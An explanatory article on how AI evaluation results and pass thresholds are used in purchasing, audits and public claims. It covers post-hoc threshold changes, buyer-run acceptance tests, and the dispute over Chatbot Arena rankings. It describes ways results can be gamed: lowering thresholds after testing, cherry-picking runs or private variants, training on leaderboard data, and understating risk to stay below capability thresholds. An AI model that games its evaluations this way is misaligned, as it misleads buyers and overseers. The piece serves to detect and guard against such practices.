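# How AI evaluation results are used in purchasing, audits and public claims, and why it matters whether pass thresholds changed after testing

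## What is a pass threshold, and how can it change after testing?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model or system that produces a score or a finding. Companies, hospitals and government agencies use evaluation results to choose which systems to buy. Auditors use them to check what a vendor has promised, and AI developers use them to decide whether to release a model and what to tell the public about it. To use a result for any of these purposes, someone has to compare it with a threshold, which is the value or description that separates a pass from a fail. People choose thresholds and can change them after seeing the score. A pass is weaker evidence about a system if someone could have changed the threshold in this way, partly for statistical reasons.

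Suppose a hospital wants software to summarise its patient notes. The software runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text. The hospital's rule is that at most 2% of summaries may contain a material error, meaning one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The hospital runs the model on 1,000 records, and its doctors find material errors in 30 of the summaries. The model's score is 3%, which is above the 2% threshold, so it fails. However, the rule still allows a model above 2% to be used if a doctor checks every summary against the full record.

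The hospital is invented, but its definition of a material error is close to a real one. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had doctors check notes that GPT-4 wrote from consultations. The doctors marked an error as "major" if leaving it uncorrected could change diagnosis or management. Real buyers don't always set a threshold for such errors. When Ontario's purchasing agency chose which AI scribes (software that drafts a medical note from a conversation) to approve for the province's health-care providers, note accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, with no minimum. A bidder could score zero on accuracy and still win approval, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

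The hospital's 3% applies to the model as tested, with a particular prompt and settings. Evaluators call their efforts to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites work by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in which changing the elicitation on certain tasks affected results much more than changing the model version did. On this view, a claim about a model's ability that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about one test configuration.

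Besides running its own test, the hospital can check whether the developer of the underlying model has published a system card, a document that accompanies a model and reports its evaluations. It can also ask the vendor for a third-party audit, in which a body that is neither the developer nor the buyer examines the vendor's claims or practices. In Ontario, 11 of the 20 approved vendors submitted no third-party audit reports on their security.

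### Four things that people call a threshold

The hospital's 2% is an acceptance criterion, a threshold that a buyer or regulator requires a system to meet before use. "Threshold" has three other common uses, and "the threshold hasn't changed" can be true in one sense and false in another.

Suppose the summariser also scores each sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be wrong, and highlights everything above 0.7 for the doctor. That 0.7 is an operating threshold, the score above which a deployed system reports a positive. Face-matching software also has one, the match score above which it reports that two photographs show the same person. If the vendor raises the summariser's threshold to 0.9, the hospital's 2% rule stays the same, but doctors see fewer warnings. The hospital would then be using the product at a setting it had not tested.

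A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Developers set these thresholds in published policies called safety frameworks. METR counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the policies contained capability thresholds. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the point at which a model can give a "novice" with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes thresholds for the computing power used in training, for the estimated probability and size of harm, and for specific outcomes that a model could make possible. According to the brief, capability thresholds are popular as a compromise,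 because computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and nobody can yet estimate the risk itself reliably.

With a capability threshold, a model passes by staying below it. A developer testing whether its model can help with biological weapons therefore has a reason to want the model to look weak, while the hospital's vendor wants its model to look able. Poor elicitation or harder questions would make the hospital's standard harder to meet but a capability threshold easier to stay under. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 experts, who generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a risk threshold.

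The last of the four is the required standard of safeguards, which is how good the protections must be once a model has crossed a capability threshold. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR excerpted, the capability threshold determined when the company should upgrade its protections, and the "Required Safeguards" were the standard that applied. Schuett and colleagues instead defined a capability threshold for their survey as a combination of abilities and adequate mitigations, and warned in a note that other people use the term for the abilities alone. The narrower sense is more useful for tracking changes, since a developer can lower the standard for safeguards without changing the level of ability that triggers them.

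### How the bar can move while the model stays the same

In the earlier example, 30 of the 1,000 summaries had material errors. The model and the summaries stay the same, but the hospital has already budgeted for the software and wants it to pass.

The simplest way to change a threshold is to change the number. The hospital decides that 3% is tolerable after all, and the model passes. It can also change the cut-off for counting a single summary as faulty. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of AI-drafted nursing notes, used two such cut-offs. The strict one counted a note as faulty if any claim in it lacked support in the transcript, and the relaxed one did so only if less than 95% of its claims had support. A note with one unsupported claim out of 25 fails under the strict cut-off but passes under the relaxed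 one. The study reported both counts, so readers can see how much the choice of cut-off affects the result.

The hospital could instead reword the definition. If "material" meant an error that *would probably* have changed treatment, rather than one that *could* have, perhaps only 14 of the 30 summaries would still count, and the score would be 1.4%. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by Augnito's research team, reports a much larger effect. The team had a language model check AI-written notes on 100 consultations for "hallucinations", meaning invented content. When they told the model to flag every claim that nobody had explicitly made in the conversation, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The rate fell to 9.1% when they told it to accept paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences and gave it medical reference material to consult.

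Augnito's second definition is defensible. If a patient describes burning stomach pain and takes antacids, a competent doctor may well write "likely peptic ulcer disease" even though neither of them said those words. Human annotators put the rate at 10.4%, far closer to the figure under the second definition. But similar averages don't show that the model and the humans flagged the same claims, and the team wrote the second set of instructions in response to the first set's results.

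Changing the test set can also change the result. Suppose the 200 longest records account for 18 of the 30 faulty summaries. If the hospital drops those records as unrepresentative, 12 errors remain in 800 summaries, and the error rate falls from 3% to 1.5%. Whether that is fair depends on how many patients with long records the hospital will use the software for.

Changing the measure can shift a result more than any plausible change to the threshold number. If each summary has 30 sentences and each faulty summary contains one wrong sentence, the hospital can report 30 errors in 30,000 sentences, a rate of 0.1%, rather than 3% of summaries. Asgari and colleagues reported hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences (191 out of 12,999). Of these, 84 were major, or about 0.65% of sentences, which is well below 2%. But the sentences came from only 450 notes, so there was roughly one major hallucination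 for every five notes. (The total pools 18 versions of the set-up, some of them much worse than others.) Rates counted by summary can be much higher. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites a study of 100 emergency-department visits in which 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained hallucinations and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential harm was low. According to the reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, published hallucination rates across studies of medical summarisation range from 1.47% to 61.6%. A buyer who sees "under 2%" in a brochure needs to ask whether that means 2% of sentences or 2% of summaries.

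The choice of average can also change whether a system passes. Suppose 900 of the hospital's summaries come from general medicine, with all 30 errors, and 100 come from day surgery, with none. The average of the two departments' error rates is 1.67%, a pass, although 3% of all the summaries are still faulty. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members, ties the choice of statistic to the test's purpose, with mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

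Some results are ambiguous, so the outcome depends on how someone interprets them. For example, two doctors might review each of the hospital's summaries and disagree about 12 of the 30. The score is 3% if a summary counts as faulty when either doctor objects, but 1.8% if both must object. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines a published example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o. The card put the model's persuasive ability at low risk in voice, but said that in text it "marginally" crossed from low into medium. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation and labelled the model medium overall. A developer could instead have pointed to the voice result, called the text result borderline, and reported low.

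Finally, the hospital can accept the fail and weaken the safeguard requirement. Its rule allows a model that scores above 2% to be used if a doctor checks every summary. If the hospital now has a doctor check only one summary in ten, the software goes into use with much less protection, even though the score and the threshold haven't changed. Small differences in the wording of a requirement matter a lot. Ontario's doctors had guidelines for manually reviewing AI-written notes, but nothing required them to attest in the software that they had done so, and the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario recommended that the software enforce it.

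Each of these is a post-hoc change because the hospital knew some or all of the results when it made the choice. Most of these choices would have been ordinary test design if the hospital had made them before it knew any results. Pre-specification means writing down the test, the measure and the threshold before the results are known; scientists usually call it preregistration. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered those interpretations in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

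### Improving the model and testing it again

A vendor that fails the hospital's test can also build a better summariser. This is what testing is for, and it differs from everything above because the system changes while the threshold stays the same. Asgari and colleagues did this repeatedly with their own product. Between two versions, they rewrote the instructions to GPT-4, and major hallucinations over 25 notes fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10, with the definition of "major" unchanged. Another version, which first broke the conversation into separate facts, produced 25 major hallucinations, and they dropped it.

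Retesting can also mislead because the vendor learns from the test. Asgari and colleagues compared versions on the same 25 consultations. This is the right way to find out which instructions work better on those consultations, but it is weaker evidence about the next patient, since some of the improvement may come from fitting the instructions to familiar conversations. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system for generating personalised content, adopted a strict rule that once the researchers had revealed the formal test data, they could not tune a later version on it and then present the same data again as independent evidence. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly advises evaluators working on elicitation to adjust prompts and settings on one part of the data, typically 70–80% of the items, and keep another 20–30% unseen for the final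 result. Its guidance calls failing to separate the two "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

So if the vendor returns with a new version, the hospital should test it on fresh records and keep the 2% rule and the definition of a material error.

### Good reasons to change a threshold

Sometimes a threshold is set in the wrong place and should be changed. One reason is saturation, which happens when a test's scores no longer separate the strongest models. If every vendor's error rate on the hospital's records is close to zero, the results don't help the hospital decide which one to buy. It needs harder records and probably a new threshold. Saturation is a worse problem for capability thresholds, because once models get nearly everything right, the test can no longer show that any of them is below the threshold.

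Faulty test items are another reason to change a threshold. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed on a widely used programming test. At least 59.4% of these problems, or about 16% of the whole test, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. Flaws on this scale are a strong argument against treating any threshold as fixed.

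But if people audit only the failures, they will mostly find reasons to raise the score. If the hospital's vendor reviews the 30 faulty summaries and persuades the doctors to clear 12 of them, the error rate falls to 1.8%, and nobody has looked for errors the doctors missed in the other 970. A fair correction would recheck a sample of those too.

The third reason to change a threshold is a better understanding of the danger, which often makes the test stricter. In the figures from Asgari and colleagues, a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major (44% against 16.7%), but omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors. A hospital that had counted only invented content and learned this after its first test would have good reason to add omissions to its definition, even though a model that had passed might now fail. Developers are in the same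 position with dangerous abilities, which they understand less well than doctors understand omitted allergies. All twelve safety frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates.

Someone can make the same edit to a pass threshold for a good reason or a convenient one, so the record of the change matters. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes one way to keep that record. The researchers fixed their pass criteria in a file before generating any data. If they later found a genuine flaw in a criterion, they would leave that file unchanged, issue a new version under its own label, and flag the deviation in any results they published under the new version. In the hospital's case, this would mean reporting that the model scored 3% and failed under the first rule, then giving its score under the second rule, with the reason for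 the change and the date.

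## How do buyers use evaluation results, and what do they ask vendors?

The hospital ran one test and made one decision, but in a larger purchase a buyer uses evaluation results several times: to choose between bids, to decide whether to accept the finished product, to monitor it in use, and to decide whether to renew the contract. Different organisations may run the test and set the threshold at each stage, so the meaning of a pass depends partly on the stage.

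The US federal government publishes its rules for buying AI and audits of how agencies do it. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets out the general rules. This memorandum, usually known as M-25-22, is by Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases at the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies. GAO staff read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible, along with officials at the Department of Commerce, which includes the standards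 institute NIST. GAO picked the purchases for variety, so its findings may not hold for federal purchases in general. All 44 also predate M-25-22, so the review is better evidence of the problems agencies had than of whether the current rules solve them.

Officials at all five described difficulties with finding technical experts, protecting government data and intellectual property, buying quickly enough to keep up with AI, defining requirements and contract terms, testing before and after the award, and working out the cost. A buyer that lacks experts, clear requirements or a way to test can do little to set a threshold or check a vendor's claim to have met one.

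### From requirement to renewal

Suppose a federal agency wants software that flags incomplete benefit applications, so that staff can ask for the missing documents early. The table shows where in the purchase the agency would use evaluation results.

| Step | Result the buyer uses | Who produces it | Who sets the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement | Performance of the current process; product demonstrations | Buyer and vendors | Buyer |
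| Tender | Model cards and benchmark scores | Vendor or the model's developer | Vendor or developer, if anyone |
| Scoring of bids | Vendors' scores, or one test of all the bidders | Vendors or buyer | Buyer |
| Acceptance test | Test of the product as set up for the buyer | Buyer, or vendor under the buyer's supervision | Buyer and vendor, in the contract |
| Monitoring | Repeated tests and reports of errors | Buyer or vendor | Buyer and vendor, in the contract |
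| Renewal | Results so far, compared with the alternatives | Buyer | Buyer |

The agency sets its requirement first. Its staff review 1,000 past applications and find 40 incomplete. They decide that the software must catch at least 36 of the 40 and wrongly flag no more than 20 of the 960 complete ones. No vendor has sent in a result yet, so nobody could have chosen these numbers to suit a particular product. M-25-22 strongly encourages agencies to define their needs as performance outcomes like these, which they can use to check vendors' claims before the award and to monitor the system afterwards.

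Some of the agencies in GAO's sample had skipped this step, and a buyer that has never written down what a product must do has no basis for failing it. Officials told GAO that the Defense Department first funded Maven, a system that looks for possible targets in images, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology as quickly as possible. Officials then found that they couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables, and they are now adding metrics and performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. GSA acquired a chatbot it hadn't asked for because the vendor of its maintenance-tracking software offered it as an extra.

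In the tender, the agency states its requirement and tells vendors what evidence to send. For LLMs, a second OMB memorandum, M-26-04, sets the minimum. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), carries out an executive order requiring LLMs bought by the government to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources for users; and a way for users to report outputs that break those principles. The cards often include benchmark scores. An agency that wants more can ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, and for benchmark scores on qualities such as honesty and accuracy.

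M-26-04 calls these two lists "thresholds" for transparency, which adds a fifth meaning to the four in the previous section. Both list documents, and neither includes a score that a model has to reach. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. The memorandum doesn't stop an agency from running its own tests, but an agency could meet the minimum by collecting documents that the vendor or developer already had.

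Buyers and vendors may also negotiate the threshold itself. M-25-22 recommends quality assurance surveillance plans, which set out how an agency will check a contractor's work. It does so partly because agencies find it hard to define performance metrics before they invite bids, and these plans allow "a more collaborative process". This makes sense when the buyer knows less about the technology than the vendor does. But the vendor may already know how its product scores, and can then argue for a measure and threshold that the product will pass. An agency that writes down its preferred threshold beforehand can at least see how much it changed during the negotiation.

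Next, the agency compares the bids. Under M-25-22, agencies "must, to the greatest extent practicable" test the products on offer, though GAO's summary of the memorandum lists this among the things that agencies are "encouraged" to do. Suppose the agency runs three bidders' software on its 1,000 applications:

- Bidder A catches 38 of the 40 incomplete applications but wrongly flags 60 complete ones.
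- Bidder B catches 36 and wrongly flags 15.
- Bidder C catches only 30 but wrongly flags just 2.

Only B meets the requirement. However, C has the highest accuracy (the share of all applications classified correctly), at 98.8%, against 98.1% for B and 93.8% for A. If the agency had awarded points for accuracy, C would have come first. *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, from the Open Contracting Partnership (OCP), a non-profit that works on public procurement, warns buyers against relying on accuracy alone. It recommends also looking at precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive, and recall, the share of positive cases that the system finds. C's precision is 94% and its recall is 75%, while B's are 71% and 90%. Which is better depends on whether a missed application is worse for the agency than a false alarm.

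Choosing such criteria takes expertise that agencies often lack. Officials working on a system to help decide veterans' benefit claims told GAO that they struggled to set effective criteria for selecting a vendor because they had too little expertise. The weight given to each criterion also matters. In Ontario, a bidder could score zero on accuracy and still win approval. M-26-04 provides a small safeguard against improvised criteria. An agency may use the vendor's disclosures more broadly to compare offers if its solicitation includes the relevant evaluation factors.

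Before the software goes live, the agency should run an acceptance test on the product as its staff will use it, because it may differ from the one in the bid. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, a newsletter article from a small research programme, points out that a reseller may have added moderation controls, an integrator may have added a document retrieval system, and the agency may supply prompts and access rules. Each can change how well the system performs. In the example, the agency should also use new applications for this test, as the hospital would for a retest.

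Contracts under M-25-22 must let the agency evaluate the system regularly once it is in use, for example every three or six months. The memorandum also encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to restore the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies that buy in a hurry can lose the ability to require testing after the purchase. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) needed a tool for drafting disaster plans and used an existing contract to meet their deadlines. They told GAO that the contract's terms didn't allow them to require any testing after the award.

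Agencies last use evaluation results when they decide whether to renew a contract, and they can do this only if someone has kept the results. FEMA staff found that a model for spotting storm and flood damage in aerial images had trouble telling different types of dwelling apart. They told the vendor but didn't document the problem, and FEMA continued with the vendor for another 12 months, though it has since retired the tool. Veterans Affairs dropped a system that looked for signs of suicidal thinking in survey responses because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. But the department recorded no lessons from the decision, although it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. GAO made one recommendation to each of four agencies, which was to collect such lessons systematically, and all four agreed.

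### What has changed in the federal rules

M-25-22 replaced an earlier memorandum from the Biden administration, and M-26-04 adds to it. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Hickok also criticized its weak coverage of older contracts. Agencies only have to add its requirements to these contracts "to the extent practicable", and should do so before extending a contract at the latest. Neither memorandum is binding for national security systems, though M-26-04 encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

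In October 2026 two large buyers turned these rules into contract language. A Pentagon memorandum of 20 October gave contracting staff templates for carrying out M-26-04. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the templates cover which documents to ask for, how to word the solicitation, and what to put in the contract. Staff can adapt them to the risk of each purchase.

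GSA's new AI clause gives the buyer more power over testing. It took effect on 19 October as a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government reserves the right to run automated assessments of an LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it decides to test. Contractors have seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the outputs less accurate. The wording sets no numerical threshold for "material", so the contractor is the first to judge whether a change is large enough to report.

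A buyer who is notified of a model change still needs to find out whether the new model is good enough. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies copy the structure of GSA's clause, which combines notice of model changes, access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. With these terms, the agency in the example could run the new model on its own applications before switching, and keep its threshold of 36 out of 40. A small company may find these terms harder to get because it lacks GSA's bargaining power.

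### When the buyer owns the test

Buyers are best protected against a vendor moving the threshold when they run the test themselves and choose the data, the measure and the pass mark. The vendor can still improve its product, but it can't drop the hard cases, redefine an error or report only the most flattering average. For independent evaluations, M-25-22 requires agencies to use data they have defined, which should resemble the data the system will handle in use and should stay hidden from the vendor. If an agency lets the vendor do the testing, it must monitor the work closely and, where practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce.

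Two projects in 2026 aimed to make such tests easier to run. In March, GSA announced a partnership with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that evaluates AI models. The center will help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. The results will support USAi, GSA's platform that gives federal staff access to AI models, and the partners will write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. GSA officials had already told GAO that they were running a set of performance tests on leading models over time, partly to find out whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices.

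*DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose, by 24 March, software for running evaluations and methods for building benchmarks that the government would define. The benchmarks should break the skills needed for a mission into measurable tasks, have clear scoring criteria, and resist gaming. They should also use open models as a baseline, so that officials can see how much better a vendor's model is than one that anyone can download. The same software would test every vendor's model. Because companies would supply the methods for building the benchmarks, the government would still need enough expertise to judge whether those methods favour anyone's product. The benchmarks must also be adaptable as models and requirements change,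 which is sensible but means that a "pass" will need a version number and a date.

Buyers need a lot of staff time to build and maintain their own tests. In the benefits example, if it takes 10 minutes to check whether an application is complete, labelling 1,000 of them takes about 167 hours. A fresh set every quarter would take nearly 670 hours a year for one fairly simple product. A harder task would need doctors, analysts or engineers, and officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said that access to experts was limited. Ready-made tests can't replace this work yet. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't exist because AI services are so varied and complex.

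Testing can also lengthen an already slow purchasing process. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs said that some contracts take two years to award, and by then the agency is no longer buying innovation. Maven's managers partly solved this by awarding small contracts to several vendors and testing their products before committing to a larger purchase. Similarly, OCP recommends that governments buying something new get access to a sandbox, a trial environment where they can test repeatedly. Either way, the buyer pays for some products it won't keep, but it finds their faults while it can still back out.

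A buyer that owns the test can also change the threshold. The June draft of the GSA clause allowed the government to suspend use of a model until the vendor had satisfactorily addressed "performance issues", whereas the final version allows suspension at any time. The government can also add to the list of things it tests, so a vendor might pass every assessment it knew about and still lose the work over a new one. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. There is a good case for letting the government stop using a harmful model quickly, without arguing about scores. But buyers should specify their tests in advance too, because a vendor can't prepare for an unwritten standard and an outsider can't tell whether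 officials applied it consistently.

### Questions to ask about "96% accurate, passed"

Most buyers often have to rely on the vendor's own results. Suppose a fourth vendor offers the benefits agency software advertised as "96% accurate, passed". On the agency's 1,000 applications, software that never flagged anything would also be 96% accurate, because 960 of them are complete. So the agency first needs to know how many incomplete applications the vendor's test contained and how many of those the software caught. It should then ask about the threshold. Here are five questions, with answers the vendor might give.

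| Question | Vendor's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Who set the threshold, and when? | Our product manager set it at 95% on 20 June. The test ended on 12 June. |
| Where did you record it? | In the test report. Our test plan of 2 May had a threshold of 97%. |
| Which version and settings did you test? | Version 3.1, which read each application three times and took the majority answer. |
| How many runs did you make? | Five. They scored 93%, 94%, 94%, 95% and 96%. |
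| What was the result under the original threshold? | 96% against 97%, so a fail. |

The dates show that the vendor chose 95% eight days after the test ended, when it could already see the score. It may have had a good reason, such as discovering that experienced clerks agree with one another on only 96% of applications, which would make 97% an unrealistic target. In that case, it should be able to produce the clerks' results. It also matters who chose the threshold, because a product manager doesn't know how many missed applications this agency can tolerate. Even an unchanged threshold of 97% might have been wrong for the agency.

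Under M-25-22, federal AI contracts must describe the vendor's testing and validation procedures. That description could include the pass threshold, but the memorandum doesn't tell agencies to find out when the vendor set it. TAIRC's list of what an evaluation record should contain includes the test dates and scoring rules. A buyer could use these to spot a threshold change made after testing if the scoring rules were also dated.

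The agency can use the second answer to judge how far to trust the first. The vendor could have edited or backdated an internal test plan, while a threshold in a signed contract or published tender is much harder to alter unnoticed. Here the test plan is more believable because it counts against the vendor. OCP advises buyers to keep detailed records of their own evaluation criteria, scoring and decisions. Those records would protect the agency's threshold of 36 out of 40, but not reveal anything about the vendor's 97%.

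The third answer may matter most for the price. Reading every application three times could take roughly three times as much computing as reading it once. If the vendor's quote covers a single reading, or if the vendor now sells version 3.2, the 96% was measured on a product that the agency isn't buying. TAIRC recommends a dated record that connects the vendor's documents to the exact service under evaluation. M-26-04 lets agencies ask for system prompts and for any changes that a reseller has made to the model, but it doesn't direct them to ask which version and settings produced a particular score.

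The vendor ran the test five times, and 96% was its best result. The average was 94.4%, below even the lowered threshold, and only two runs reached 95%. If all five runs used the same software, the agency should expect a result closer to the average. If the vendor improved the software between runs, the last version may really be better, but the vendor should test it on new applications. None of the guidance discussed here tells buyers to ask how many runs a vendor made. TAIRC comes closest, since its list includes sample sizes, uncertainty and adverse results, and the four lower scores should count as adverse results. M-25-22 recommends results detailed enough to reproduce, which would help an agency that had time to repeat the test.

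The last question is the most direct, but it is missing from both OMB memoranda, OCP's tips and TAIRC's list. Their guidance mostly covers whether a test was relevant and repeatable, and whether the product has changed since. A vendor could satisfy all of that and still have lowered the threshold after seeing the score. M-25-22 already requires contracts to describe how the vendor tests, so an agency could close this gap itself by adding a sentence there that requires the vendor to report its result under every threshold it has used for that test, with the date and reason for each change.

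## How do evaluation results become public claims, and who can challenge them?

A test result usually goes through several documents before it reaches the public, and most of them leave out something the previous one contained. The fourth vendor didn't need to invent anything to advertise its software as "96% accurate, passed", but a buyer who reads the advertisement doesn't learn that the vendor ran the test five times, missed its own threshold and then lowered it.

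Suppose the vendor trained its own model, chose the best of three variants, and ran each test on 1,000 applications.

| Document | What it contains | What the reader can no longer see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test log | Scores for all three variants; five runs of the chosen one, from 93% to 96%; three readings of each application; the 97% and 95% thresholds | Nothing |
| System card | 96%, plus or minus 1.2 points, from three readings; the 95% threshold | The other two variants, the four lower runs and the 97% threshold |
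| Launch post | A bar at 96%, above a line at 95% | The margin of error and the three readings |
| Leaderboard | Second place, with 96% | The threshold |
| Sales deck | "96% accurate, passed" | What it passed |

Even without the other omissions, readers couldn't tell from this result whether the software meets either threshold, because the margin of error is too wide. A score of 96% on 1,000 applications is compatible with a true accuracy of about 94.8% to 97.2%.

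Samadi accepts that a system card can't reproduce a developer's whole internal record, but argues that readers should be able to follow the steps from task to result, from result to threshold, and from threshold to safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o preserved much of this. In the section on persuasion, OpenAI compared the model with human-written articles and human audio, reported effects both immediately and a week later, and stated that it had registered its thresholds in advance. But the section opens with the label "Medium", which is much easier to repeat than the separate results for text and voice.

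Public claims can also omit the safeguards used during testing. If a developer tests a model with its misuse filters switched on, the result applies to the model and filters together. Samadi warns that readers who see only that result may credit the model with safety that comes partly from the system around it. A company that licensed the model without the filters would then be relying on a test of a different system.

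To judge a claim about a model's ability, readers often most need to know the test settings. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron reran SWE-bench Verified, the programming test that OpenAI later abandoned, on OpenAI's o1 model and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. By Reiter's account, OpenAI's changes to the test "could perhaps be justified" but made comparison with other systems meaningless. Outsiders can challenge a score like this only if they have access to the model and know enough about the settings to tell whether they are running the same test.

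### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the operator's reply

The best-documented challenge to a public ranking concerns Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one competitor will beat the other. On Arena's scale, a model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

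*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined about 2 million Arena battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories. It also sampled battles from January to March 2025 to find unreleased models that developers were testing anonymously. It found 27 from Meta, all tested shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 43 when Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images was included.

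A provider could publish the variant with the best private score and withdraw the rest. Bradley–Terry scores assume a fair sample of each model's battles. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores breaks that assumption, because the highest score is usually due partly to luck.

Singh and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by simulation, but their paper gives inconsistent figures. The summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from testing 20.

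They then tested this on the real site by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different labels, without telling the operator. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A provider that kept only the better score would have gained several places in both cases, even though the two copies in the first case were identical.

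Singh and colleagues also objected that providers with more models on the site, or whose models appear more often, see more of the prompts that voters write. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) shared 29.7%. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka. The operator had officially retired 47 models and had almost stopped showing 205 others without announcing it.

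When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose by 112% in relative terms, with little benefit on other tasks. So a provider could climb the ranking by training its model on what Arena's voters like, without making it more useful to other people.

LMArena, as the operator was then called, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gain depended on the researchers' arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. A lead of 11 points means winning about 52% of battles. LMArena also pointed out that the two identical models' scores had overlapping margins of error, and that ArenaHard uses a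 fixed set of 500 questions and a language model as the judge.

The last objection is fair, and the conference version's abstract names ArenaHard as the source of the 112% figure. The objection about overlapping margins is weaker. The complaint was that a provider could submit one model twice and publish the higher score, which is possible because scores vary by chance, not that the identical models differed in quality. The operator's better argument is that new votes correct the error. That should work for models that stay on the site for a long time, but providers publish launch posts in the first week.

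LMArena also argued that helping providers find their best model is good. This is true if the variants really differ in quality and the provider releases the winner, so the number of private tests alone doesn't show how much Meta's score was inflated.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the private testing was secret. LMSYS (2024), which ran the site earlier, published a policy in March 2024 that let a provider test an unreleased model anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw the model. LMArena was right that this policy had been public for a year. But in its reply it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider could test multiple variants, so a small laboratory reading the old policy might not have realised that it could submit 27 variants.

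Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Some of the researchers came from the research arm of Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. The operator had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, which it said was two to three times as many as companies such as OpenAI and xAI had tested. The operator needs model developers to take part, and it now sells them evaluations. By June 2026 that service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

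### What Meta submitted for Llama 4

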